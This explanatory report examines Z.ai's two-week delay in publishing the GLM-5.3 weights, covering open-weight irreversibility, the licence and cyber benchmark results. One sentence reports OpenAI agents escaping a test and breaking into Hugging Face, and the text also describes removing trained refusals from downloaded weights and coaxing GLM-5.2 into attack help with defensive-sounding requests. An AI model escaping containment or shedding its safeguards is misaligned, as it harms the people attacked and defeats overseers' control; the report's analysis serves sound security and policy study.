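# Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights over cyber capabilities

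## What are model weights, and who is Z.ai?

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an AI model for writing software, as a service on its own servers, but held back the files that would let anyone else run it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company expected, and that Z.ai wanted two weeks to test it and strengthen its controls. Z.ai published the files on 28 August.

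### Weights, open weights and hosted access

The files contain the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with its weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program that does this calculation is fairly short and often public. The weights are the expensive part, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

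The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion weights in 1.51 terabytes of files, or about two bytes per weight. The files fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is harder, because the chips need the weights in fast memory and few individuals own a machine with enough of it. Anyone who has the weights can shrink them by storing each one less precisely (engineers call this quantization), which lowers quality somewhat. In *9 posts tagged “glm”*, Willison describes running a three-bit version of GLM-4.5 Air, a smaller Z.ai model with 106 billion weights, in 48 gigabytes of memory on a laptop.

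Most people never handle a model's weights because they use hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor those requests, block some of them, close an account, or replace the model at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the licence may restrict how they are used. News reports often call such models "open source", as Z.ai does, although strictly that term would also cover the training data and code.

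Companies other than the developer can host an open-weight model as a service. The day after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, Willison could choose among nine providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Each host can keep logs and set its own rules. A user who dislikes all of them can run the model at home or on rented machines, so that no model provider receives their prompts.

### Why publication cannot be undone

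If Z.ai published a model and later regretted it, the company could delete the files from Hugging Face and ModelScope, the two sites linked in its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. It could not delete copies that other people had already downloaded, because "no remote switch can revoke the copy in your hands" (The Context, *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open*, 2026). Those people could also post their copies elsewhere.

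People also copy and modify the weights. Hugging Face's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, at one point showed 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 quantized versions, and three versions that other developers had trained further. One machine can download the same files many times, but even a small fraction of those downloads is far more copies than anyone could trace.

A corrected version would not help much either. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish new files alongside the old ones and hope that people switch, whereas a phone maker can push an update to every handset. People who wanted the old model for its dangerous abilities are the least likely to switch, and the developer would not know who they were. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said that an attacker can run such a model "with zero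 visibility to any provider or defender". Someone who plans an attack through ChatGPT, by contrast, risks being detected and banned.

Downloading a model also weakens the developer's safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from helping with harm. The download doesn't include the filters that run on Z.ai's servers. It does include any tendency to refuse that was trained into the weights, but the new owner can train the model to stop refusing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI evaluator, added a caveat to its GLM-5.2 test results that users who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well it resists trick prompts (CAISI, 2026). In August, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

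The time before publication is therefore unusually important. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights came out, and found among other things that the model would assist in developing working attack code. The developer of a hosted model can respond to such a finding by adding a filter the same week, but people who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 kept the files. How much harm follows from a release depends on what the model can do and how soon an equally capable one would have appeared anyway, and a developer that misjudges either cannot take the weights back.

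### How a model gains new abilities after its basic training

Developers build models like these in two broad stages. They first train a base model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. For GLM-5, the February 2026 model that began the current line, this training covered 28.5 trillion fragments, according to *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026). A base model contains a lot of knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives. The second stage, post-training, includes all later training and shapes the model to follow instructions and finish tasks.

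The main method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. Software suits this method well because a computer can run the result and test whether it works. The GLM-5 Team applied the method first to reasoning problems, then to tasks in which the model acts as an agent (using tools over many steps), and then to general behaviour. The team also trained the model to retain what it had learned in earlier rounds. In its annual results, the company mentions more than 10,000 software engineering environments in which the model could attempt tasks.

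Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. On the model's page, the company credited the whole improvement to further post-training and said that cyber capability had grown faster than expected as that work expanded. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments.

By the time of the August delay, GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and Z.ai's repository names tools that anyone can use to train them further. Z.ai was therefore withholding the results of additional post-training on a foundation that outsiders already had in one form. The withheld version still mattered because repeating that work would take expertise, suitable practice tasks and a lot of computing power.

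### From a crash to a working exploit

Reports on GLM-5.3 mention both "finding" and "exploiting" flaws, which are different tasks. Suppose a program that opens picture files sets aside memory for a 100-character title. When someone gives it a file with a 5,000-character title, it copies the whole title anyway, overwrites whatever was stored next to that space, and crashes.

So far this is only a bug. It becomes a vulnerability if outsiders can trigger it and gain something by doing so. There is little to gain if the program runs on one designer's computer and opens only that designer's own pictures, but if it runs on a web server that accepts pictures from strangers, any of them can crash the server and possibly do worse.

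Doing worse takes an exploit, meaning working code that uses the vulnerability to make the program do what the attacker wants. The attacker has to learn what sits in the neighbouring memory and choose the surplus characters so that the program, instead of crashing, goes on to carry out the attacker's instructions. Modern operating systems make this difficult. They shuffle the layout of memory and refuse to run data as if it were code, and an attacker may need to combine two or three separate flaws to get past such defences. Plenty of crashes never lead to an exploit. (Other vulnerabilities involve no crash at all, such as a web page that forgets to ask for a password, and these can be trivial to exploit.)

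This is why a model's score for finding vulnerabilities can be a poor guide to how much the model would help an attacker. Z.ai reported on GLM-5.3's page that the largest gains over GLM-5.2 were in the later steps, which involve turning a known flaw into a working attack.

All of these skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both defence and attack. A company's security team looks for the overlong title to fix the program, and it may well write an exploit too, since a working demonstration is the surest way to show that a flaw is serious. From the outside, this work looks much like an attacker's. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that people on Russian-language hacker forums were discussing how easily they could talk GLM-5.2 into helping. Axios reported that a sentence such as "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks", which an honest administrator might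 also type, was sometimes enough.

Refusing all such requests can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported. It had that option because Z.ai had published the model's weights.

### Z.ai and its earlier releases

Z.ai is the English name of Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. The company gives 2019 as its founding year. Its shares trade in Hong Kong under a third name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Trading began on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. The offering raised over HK$4.3 billion (about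 US$552 million) and made the company the first developer of large language models to go public, as Yicai Global reported in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*.

Z.ai is growing quickly and losing a lot of money. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports revenue of 724 million yuan, more than double the year before, and a loss of 4.7 billion yuan. About 74% of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines and 26% from hosted access, where revenue had almost quadrupled in a year. Because Z.ai sells hosted access as well as giving away weights, offering GLM-5.3 only as a service for two weeks was not clearly a commercial sacrifice.

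The company is also on the Entity List, a US export blacklist. The US government added Zhipu and nine related companies in a rule dated 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), on the ground that their AI research advances China's military modernization. Suppliers need a licence to send them goods or technology subject to American export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. Zhipu said in a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs that the decision had no basis in fact and would not materially affect its business. The listing limits what the company can receive, but it does not stop the company from publishing weights or, by itself, bar Americans from downloading them.

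Z.ai had published model weights for years, on increasingly permissive terms. The licence for GLM-130B, an early model, forbade uses that might undermine China's national security. In 2025 the company moved to the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the material so long as they keep the copyright notice attached. Willison recorded that licence for GLM-4.5 in July 2025, for GLM-4.6 two months later, and for GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 in 2026. Z.ai did not release the weights of some models, including the image-reading model GLM-5V-Turbo.

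Z.ai published the weights promptly, though not always immediately. Its list of models, *New Released*, dates GLM-5 to 12 February 2026, GLM-5.1 to 7 April and GLM-5.2 to 16 June. Willison noted GLM-5's weights on 11 February, but time zones probably explain the difference. Paying users had access to the two later models before the weights came out. They could use GLM-5.1 from 27 March, according to the website Build Fast with AI, a weaker source, and GLM-5.2 from 13 June, according to Willison.

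| Model | Hosted access from | Weights public from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11–12 February 2026 | 11–12 February 2026 | none apparent |
| GLM-5.1 | 27 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 3 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days |

Z.ai made openness central to its launch of GLM-5.2. Some users had just lost access to other developers' frontier models for what Z.ai called non-technical reasons. In response, Z.ai's launch statement, reposted in *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026), promised "radical openness". SemiAnalysis quotes another line from the launch: "no regional limits, technical access without borders". Z.ai was offering customers a model that nobody, including Z.ai, could take away from them.

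Two months later, Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights. The wait was only three days longer than the one for GLM-5.1, if the March date is right, but the stated reason was new. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights.

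## What did Z.ai hold back, and when and on what terms did it release it?

Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks, but anyone who paid for the GLM Coding Plan, its subscription for programmers, could run the model on Z.ai's servers from launch day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 for subscribers, announces an evaluation by selected security partners and promises the weights in two weeks |
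| 18 August | Z.ai lists GLM-5.3 among the new models in its developer documentation |
| 25 August | Z.ai creates a repository for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face |
| 26 August | Z.ai releases the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, weights included, and announces on X (US time) when the GLM-5.3 weights will follow |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the GLM-5.3 weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope |

### Who could use the model during the delay

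According to Z.ai's Chinese launch notice, reported by the news site DoNews, all Coding Plan subscribers had access to the model on launch day, as did users of ZCode, Z.ai's programming tool, and AutoClaw, its productivity tool. Several other coding platforms, including Trae, CodeBuddy, Qoder and OpenCode, offered early access. Z.ai also reset every subscriber's usage quota at 13:00, so those who had used up their allowance could start using the new model immediately.

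Programmers who wanted to use GLM-5.3 in their own software through Z.ai's API had to wait a little longer. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted in *GLM-5.3* on launch day that only the Coding Plan offered the model so far. The API may have opened on 18 August, the date Z.ai gives for the model in *New Released*. As with GLM-5.2, that date seems to mark general availability rather than subscribers' first use.

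Ordinary subscribers were using GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai announced the security partners' evaluation, which fits poorly with the staged release the company had described. Lambert quotes Z.ai's promise that "selected security partners will first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings". Broader access and the API would come next, and the complete weights last.

Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme, starting with selected launch partners and adding others later. These partners may have had a less restricted version than subscribers, but Z.ai did not say what they could do that subscribers could not, and none of the launch-day reports names them.

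The delay affected someone planning an attack only if they needed the weights, because subscribers could already ask GLM-5.3 security questions, subject to Z.ai's filters and monitoring.

### Whether Z.ai kept its date

Z.ai released the weights on the schedule it had announced. In the launch post, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes, the company wrote that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks". The Chinese notice gives the timing as two weeks after the launch in one place and within two weeks in another. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported on 29 August that Z.ai had opened the weights for download the previous evening, two weeks after the 14 August launch.

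Patrick Cornelißen of the German site KIberblick wrote in *GLM-5.3* that the announced date had passed before the weights appeared. This looks like a slip, because in the same article he dates the weights to 28 August, concludes that Z.ai delivered as announced, and mentions no earlier date that the company could have missed.

*GLM-5.3*, by the Italian site noze, dates the release to 25 August, three days too early. That date seems to come from Hugging Face's metadata for *GLM-5.3*, which shows that Z.ai created the repository on the 25th. Z.ai probably created it privately, uploaded the files over several days and opened it to the public later. Cornelißen also found that Unsloth, a developer of compressed versions of open-weight models, had been offering its versions of GLM-5.3 since the 28th.

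That evening Z.ai published 141 weight files, about 756 gigabytes in all. They total half the size of GLM-5.2's files because Z.ai stored most of the weights in one byte each instead of two. It also posted a two-byte version. Hugging Face lets developers make people request access before they download a model, but the metadata shows that Z.ai left this option off, so anyone could download the files without giving a reason.

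### Why Z.ai held the weights

Z.ai's fullest account of the unexpected growth in cyber capability is on its documentation page for *GLM-5.3*. The company had expected the security tasks in post-training to make the model better at finding and reasoning about vulnerabilities. It was surprised by how quickly the ability kept growing as training expanded, and that the model went beyond spotting isolated flaws and began to plan complete chains of exploitation, in which each step prepares the next.

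Z.ai discusses this under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability". "Emergent" usually describes an ability that nobody trained for. The word only partly fits here, because Z.ai did give the model security training and says it failed to foresee how far the effects of that training would extend. That gives Z.ai some reason to distrust its own forecasts, which makes it easier to understand why it paused before releasing the weights, a step it can't reverse.

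The company planned to use the time to evaluate the model and harden it. In the Chinese launch notice, which is more specific about the hardening than the English statement, Z.ai said it would limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. Baptista and Chen likewise reported security assessments and stronger safeguards.

Even a thorough evaluation does not change the model. Hardening carries over to a downloaded copy only if it changes the weights, and Z.ai did not announce how much of the work would change them.

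### What Z.ai disclosed about the review

Outsiders have very little by which to judge the review. As far as a public search can establish, Z.ai did not announce in advance which result would stop the release, name the person or committee with the power to refuse it, or publish the results afterwards. A developer might require, for example, that the hardened model fail a certain set of attack tasks before release, or that the security partners be unable to remove its refusals within a given number of days.

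Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, published with the weights on Hugging Face, includes the remark about faster growth than expected and a long table of benchmark scores but does not mention the review. When the weights came out, Zixuan Li, whom IT Home describes as the head of Z.ai, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. In its account of Li's statement, IT Home reports no findings, does not mention hardening, and does not specify whether Li made the decision or only announced it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation but also gives no results.

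It is therefore unclear whether the hardening changed the published weights. The model card lists the same cyber scores that Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai may have reused its launch table, since a footnote to another score carries the launch date. In that case, the scores describe the model before the review. Hardening that only taught the model to refuse more requests might also have left the scores unchanged. Either way, the scores do not show whether Z.ai limited the model's potential use in cyberattacks.

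Z.ai had reasons to keep some of this private. A list of the prompts that got past the safeguards would help attackers, and a full report on the model's best exploits could too. But the company could have published its criteria, or a one-page summary of what the partners tried, with little risk of helping attackers.

The timing also leaves doubt about whether the review could have stopped the release. Z.ai promised to publish the weights in two weeks, but also to publish them once the necessary evaluations were complete. It could keep both promises only if the review finished on schedule and found nothing serious enough to stop the release. Z.ai published on the fourteenth day. It had set up the repository three days earlier and announced the date on the 26th, so it had apparently decided by then. This sequence is consistent with a review that went well, but also with a release that was never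 really in question. In Cornelißen's view, outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks, and nothing the company has published since the launch contradicts that.

### The licence

Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 licence with the weights rather than at launch, and did not use its usual MIT licence. The new licence is short and bilingual. The fullest reading of it, by noze, found that it follows MIT almost word for word apart from one condition.

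Anyone may use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model, as under the MIT license. Z.ai added explicit permission to run, deploy and fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) and to make derivative works from it.

The permissions in the MIT text apply to software and its documentation, and lawyers can argue about whether model weights are software. Z.ai settled this in the GLM-5.3 licence by defining "Software" to include the weights, the parameters, the configuration files and the code for training and running the model.

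The added condition concerns companies that meet two tests:

- The company runs a "Model as a Service" business. It gives other people access to run or fine-tune a model, in a way that lets them exercise meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data.
- The company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

A company that meets both must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

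Model as a Service does not include products for end users that use the model inside a particular feature, or services that only pass requests on to models hosted elsewhere, whatever the company's revenue. A carmaker with $100 billion in revenue could therefore build GLM-5.3 into a dashboard assistant without asking permission.

That leaves the very largest cloud companies. The revenue test counts everything a group earns, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a retailer or search company with a cloud division would easily meet it. Most of the specialised hosts that many developers use would fall well below the threshold, and for them and nearly everybody else the licence works like the MIT licence.

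It is less clear which uses a large cloud company must submit for review. Both noze and Cornelißen summarise the clause as requiring a review before any commercial use. Read literally, that could include internal projects that use GLM-5.3 at a company that also runs a hosting business. According to IT Home, Li described a narrower requirement, which applies only to companies that intend to offer GLM-5.3 itself to outside customers. A cautious legal department would probably ask Z.ai before relying on the narrower reading.

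The clause makes one kind of use depend on the licensor's approval, which is enough to disqualify GLM-5.3 as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the most widely used one.

The clause is a weak safety measure. It does not restrict what anyone may do with the model, and it does not apply to small hosts or people who run the weights on their own machines, where an attacker would most likely go. It might lead a big cloud company to screen requests more carefully, although such companies already have more staff for that than most. The clause could also help Z.ai commercially, because Z.ai sells hosted access to GLM-5.3 and the companies that must seek its approval are the ones best able to undercut it. Z.ai calls the requirement a security review, but the wording does not show whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more. The requirement has no end date, unlike the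 two-week delay.

### The smaller model

Two days before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports that the model had appeared on OpenRouter the week before, free to use, under the codename Ox Alpha and without its developer's name. Users soon guessed that it came from Z.ai. Flash has 320 billion weights but uses only 18 billion at a time, which makes it much cheaper to run. It accepts images and video as well as text.

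Z.ai published the Flash weights on 26 August, the day it announced the model, under the ordinary MIT licence with no review clause. The anonymous preview let people use Flash before they could download it, but Z.ai did not present that week as a safety measure. *New Released* describes Flash in terms of vision, efficiency and office work, and does not mention cybersecurity, which takes up half of the entry for GLM-5.3. The delay was evidently a decision about GLM-5.3 alone and not a new rule for all the company's releases that month.

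On 2 September noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash on Hugging Face and 94,403 of GLM-5.3. Flash had been out two days longer, but the gap is probably mostly because far more people have a machine that can run it.

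## Which test results prompted the delay?

Z.ai did not name a score that made it hold back the GLM-5.3 weights. On launch day, it published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to compare models), and GLM-5.3 had improved on all three. The table shows Z.ai's figures from the *GLM-5.3* model card alongside those for three closed models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

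| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, two hours (of 869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours (of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

The CyberGym result drew the most attention because GLM-5.3 beat the closed models. The ExploitGym and ExploitBench results are better evidence that the model had become more dangerous. GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on both, but it completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours as GLM-5.2 did and more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score.

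### CyberGym: triggering a known flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by fuzzing, or feeding a program enormous numbers of random inputs until one breaks it, and the projects have since fixed them. In the standard version of the test, the model receives the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, including roughly where it is and what causes it. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run each attempt, read the error message and try again.

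For the picture program described earlier, the model would learn that the code mishandles long titles and would have to produce a file that crashes the program, but it would not have to take over the computer.

The scoring is automatic. The program contains extra checks, called sanitizers, that halt it with an error report when it misuses memory. To pass, the model's input must set off a sanitizer in the old version of the program but not in the fixed version. The second condition rules out inputs that trigger a different bug, which are common. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the model caused a crash in 99.4% of the tasks but caused the right crash in only 83.8%.

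Z.ai's model card describes CyberGym as a test of "vulnerability discovery", which makes the test sound harder than it is, because the description tells the model where to look. The same paper's results for an older model, GPT-4.1, collected in noze's *GLM-5.3*, show how much this helps. GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.45% of cases when it had only the code, 9.36% when it also had the description, and 17.12% when it had the crash report and the fix as well. Z.ai does not state which version of the test it used, but its earlier models are on the public leaderboard for the standard version.

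The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, so a high score reveals little about a model's ability to find other flaws, such as a website that fails to check passwords. In June 2026 the same Berkeley group published a broader successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model can find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it. Z.ai's launch table has no score for that test. Evidence that GLM models find unknown flaws has to come from elsewhere, such as the 2,436 findings in Z.ai's public register.

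### Why the lead over Mythos 5 means little

GLM-5.3 scored 0.7 points more than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a difference of about ten tasks. Z.ai ran each task once. If the 1,507 tasks are a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of GLM-5.3's score is

√(0.845 × 0.155 / 1,507) ≈ 0.0093,

or about 0.9 percentage points. A different sample of the same size would typically move the score by about that much. Mythos 5's score has a similar error, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.3 points, so the lead is roughly half of one standard error.

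Both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But a ten-task lead would still be statistically convincing only if the models had got different results on about 26 tasks or fewer. Each failed more than 230, so they very likely differed on many more than that. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the larger gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which is 7.3 points, or about 110 tasks.

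CyberGym has also become too easy to separate the strongest models. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, while all eight models on Z.ai's card score between 77% and 85%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* had already reported a higher score than GLM-5.3's, 85.6%, for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to verified defenders.

### ExploitGym: turning the crash into an attack

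ExploitGym begins where CyberGym ends. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, give the model an input that already triggers the flaw, along with a description, the source code and the compiled program. By default they withhold the fix. The model has to develop the input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. (This was the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.)

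The targets are ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and V8, which runs the code in web pages in the Chrome browser. The paper describes 898 tasks, and Z.ai reports results on 869. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passes 24.9% of tasks in two hours and 33.7% in six. The 216 and 293 tasks on Z.ai's card are the same percentages of 869, so the two companies probably used the same reduced set.

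The test system places a freshly generated secret, called a flag, where an ordinary user cannot read it. The model must break in, read the flag and submit it. An AI judge then reviews the record of the attempt to see whether the model exploited the intended flaw or found an easier way in. This second check rules out many break-ins. GLM-5.1 captured 11 flags, but only 4 counted as successes. The judge appears reliable, since the better of the two the researchers tried agreed with human experts in all 58 cases where the experts reached a verdict.

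The rule makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but it excludes break-ins through flaws other than the intended one, which a defender would also worry about. Z.ai gives one number for each time limit and does not report flags separately.

The main ExploitGym results come from targets with standard defences switched off, including the shuffling of memory addresses, so GLM-5.3's 105 successes don't mean that 105 attacks would work on a well-maintained computer. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with those defences on, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, fell from 157 successes to 45. GPT-5.5 fell from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3. Z.ai does not mention defences in its notes and presumably left them off too. If GLM-5.3 followed the same pattern, its successes would fall from 105 to between about 6 and 30.

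However, solving all 869 tasks is not realistic. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and all the models in the paper together solved only 239 of the 898, including runs with extra time. GLM-5.3 solved only 12% of the whole set, but a much larger share of the tasks that anyone has shown to be solvable.

### What two hours buys

ExploitGym's time limit favours models that write quickly. A model that produces more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, per second can try more ideas before time runs out. Z.ai calculated each model's time rather than simply timing its runs. It worked out how long the model would have needed at its typical public speed, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and added the time spent running tools. The speeds were 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

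In two hours, GLM-5.3 could write at most about 828,000 tokens at 115 per second, while Kimi K3 could write at most 288,000 at 40 per second. These are upper limits because running tools takes up some of the time. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36, so GLM-5.3 looks almost three times as good.

The six-hour results allow a fairer comparison. Kimi K3 could write up to 864,000 tokens in six hours, slightly more than GLM-5.3 could in two, and it solved 70 tasks. With about the same number of tokens, GLM-5.3's lead shrinks from nearly 3:1 to 3:2. GLM-5.3 is still better at this work, but much of the larger gap comes from its speed.

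A fast model would help an attacker, but speed depends heavily on the hardware. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model only as fast as their own machines allow, and usually has more than two hours. Speed also complicates OpenAI's figures. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company ran ExploitGym on an internal service that was faster than its public one and then rescaled the times, which pushed some estimated times past the limit.

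Z.ai gives no speed for GLM-5.2, so part of the rise from 29 tasks to 105 could also be due to speed. But speed can't be the main explanation, because GLM-5.2 still solved only 39 tasks when it had six hours instead of two.

### ExploitBench: how far up the ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives each model 300 turns rather than a time limit. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley object that a time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow that day.

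ExploitBench is narrower than ExploitGym and in one respect harder. It contains 41 known bugs, all in V8, and keeps the same defences enabled as in users' copies of Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers it. An attacker is in much the same position the day after a security update, when the patch is public but many people have not installed it.

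The model can earn up to 16 flags for each bug, grouped into five stages, rather than a single pass or fail. A flag here is an item on a checklist, not a hidden secret as in ExploitGym. For each stage, the right-hand columns give the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each of two models earned at least one flag in Lee and Brumley's main runs.

| Stage | Flags | GLM-5.1 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
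| Run the code that the patch changed | 2 | 38 | 41 |
| Trigger the bug | 3 | 13 | 37 |
| Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 3 | 35 |
| Learn addresses, or read or write memory, outside the sandbox | 5 | 0 | 21 |
| Take control of the program | 2 | 0 | 18 |

The sandbox walls off the memory that holds a web page's data, so that a bug in V8 does not immediately expose the rest of the browser. Most models in the study stopped at the sandbox or well before it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) likens escaping the sandbox and running code of the attacker's choosing to taking over an entire browser tab.

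A program grades each exploit without an AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the test with different memory layouts, so a model cannot pass by hard-coding an address that happened to work once.

Z.ai ran each bug three times, pooled the flags from the three runs, and averaged the percentages over the 41 bugs. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% corresponds to nearly 9 of the 16 flags on a typical bug, compared with about 4 for GLM-5.2.

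That average doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 escaped the sandbox, which is the most important fact about the model. The first three stages contain 9 flags, so a model that completed them on almost every bug but never escaped the sandbox would score about 54%. A model that took full control on 14 bugs and managed no more than a crash on the other 27 would score about the same, but would be far more useful to an attacker. Z.ai published no breakdown by stage, so GLM-5.3's score could reflect either pattern or something in between. Outside testers later examined the model.

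### How much the settings matter

Published scores for the same model on these tests can differ widely. GPT-5.5 passed about 13% of the ExploitGym tasks in the original paper and 15.1% in OpenAI's July figures, but Neowin reported 25.95% in June. On ExploitBench, Anthropic gives it 34% and OpenAI 47.9%. The tool that runs the model, the amount of reasoning it may do and the number of attempts all affect the score.

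Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on all three benchmarks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at maximum reasoning. It set no time limit for CyberGym. It took sensible steps against cheating, such as removing the projects' version history from the CyberGym tasks, and it cut off nearly all internet access. Anthropic used the ExploitBench researchers' simple runner for Mythos 5. Such a choice can affect results. Lee and Brumley found that GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory inside the sandbox on 13 bugs with the simple runner and on 20 with OpenAI's own programming tool.

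Z.ai's card also lists 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench without giving a source, while OpenAI's July table lists 73.5%. Differences of a few points between companies' models are therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability. The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is more reliable because both models come from Z.ai and the gaps are much larger.

### Mythos 5 or Fable 5?

News reports differ on which Anthropic model Z.ai compared with its own. Baptista and Chen name Mythos 5. Axios names Fable 5, and the column in Z.ai's model card is headed "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)".

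Mythos 5 is the right label for the cybersecurity rows. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version, with filters that detect cybersecurity requests and usually pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 doesn't have those filters and is reserved for vetted partners. All the cyber tests consistently triggered Fable 5's filters, so Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for it and said that it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. If Z.ai's column showed Fable 5 with its fallback to Opus 4.8, the scores would be close to 78.1% on CyberGym and 40% on ExploitBench.

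The column's scores of 83.8% and 78.0% are exactly those Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. The ExploitGym results, 181 and 247, are about twice those of Opus 4.8, so they cannot plausibly come from the fallback either. Z.ai seems to have used one heading for the whole column. It fits the coding tests, where Fable 5 usually answers without the fallback, but not the cyber tests.

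With the correction, GLM-5.3 did well against a model that Anthropic would not let the public use. In every row of the table, it was ahead of Opus 4.8, which is roughly what a Fable 5 user gets for security work. Once the weights were out, anyone with the hardware could use that ability without a company's filters.

### Was the skill "emergent"?

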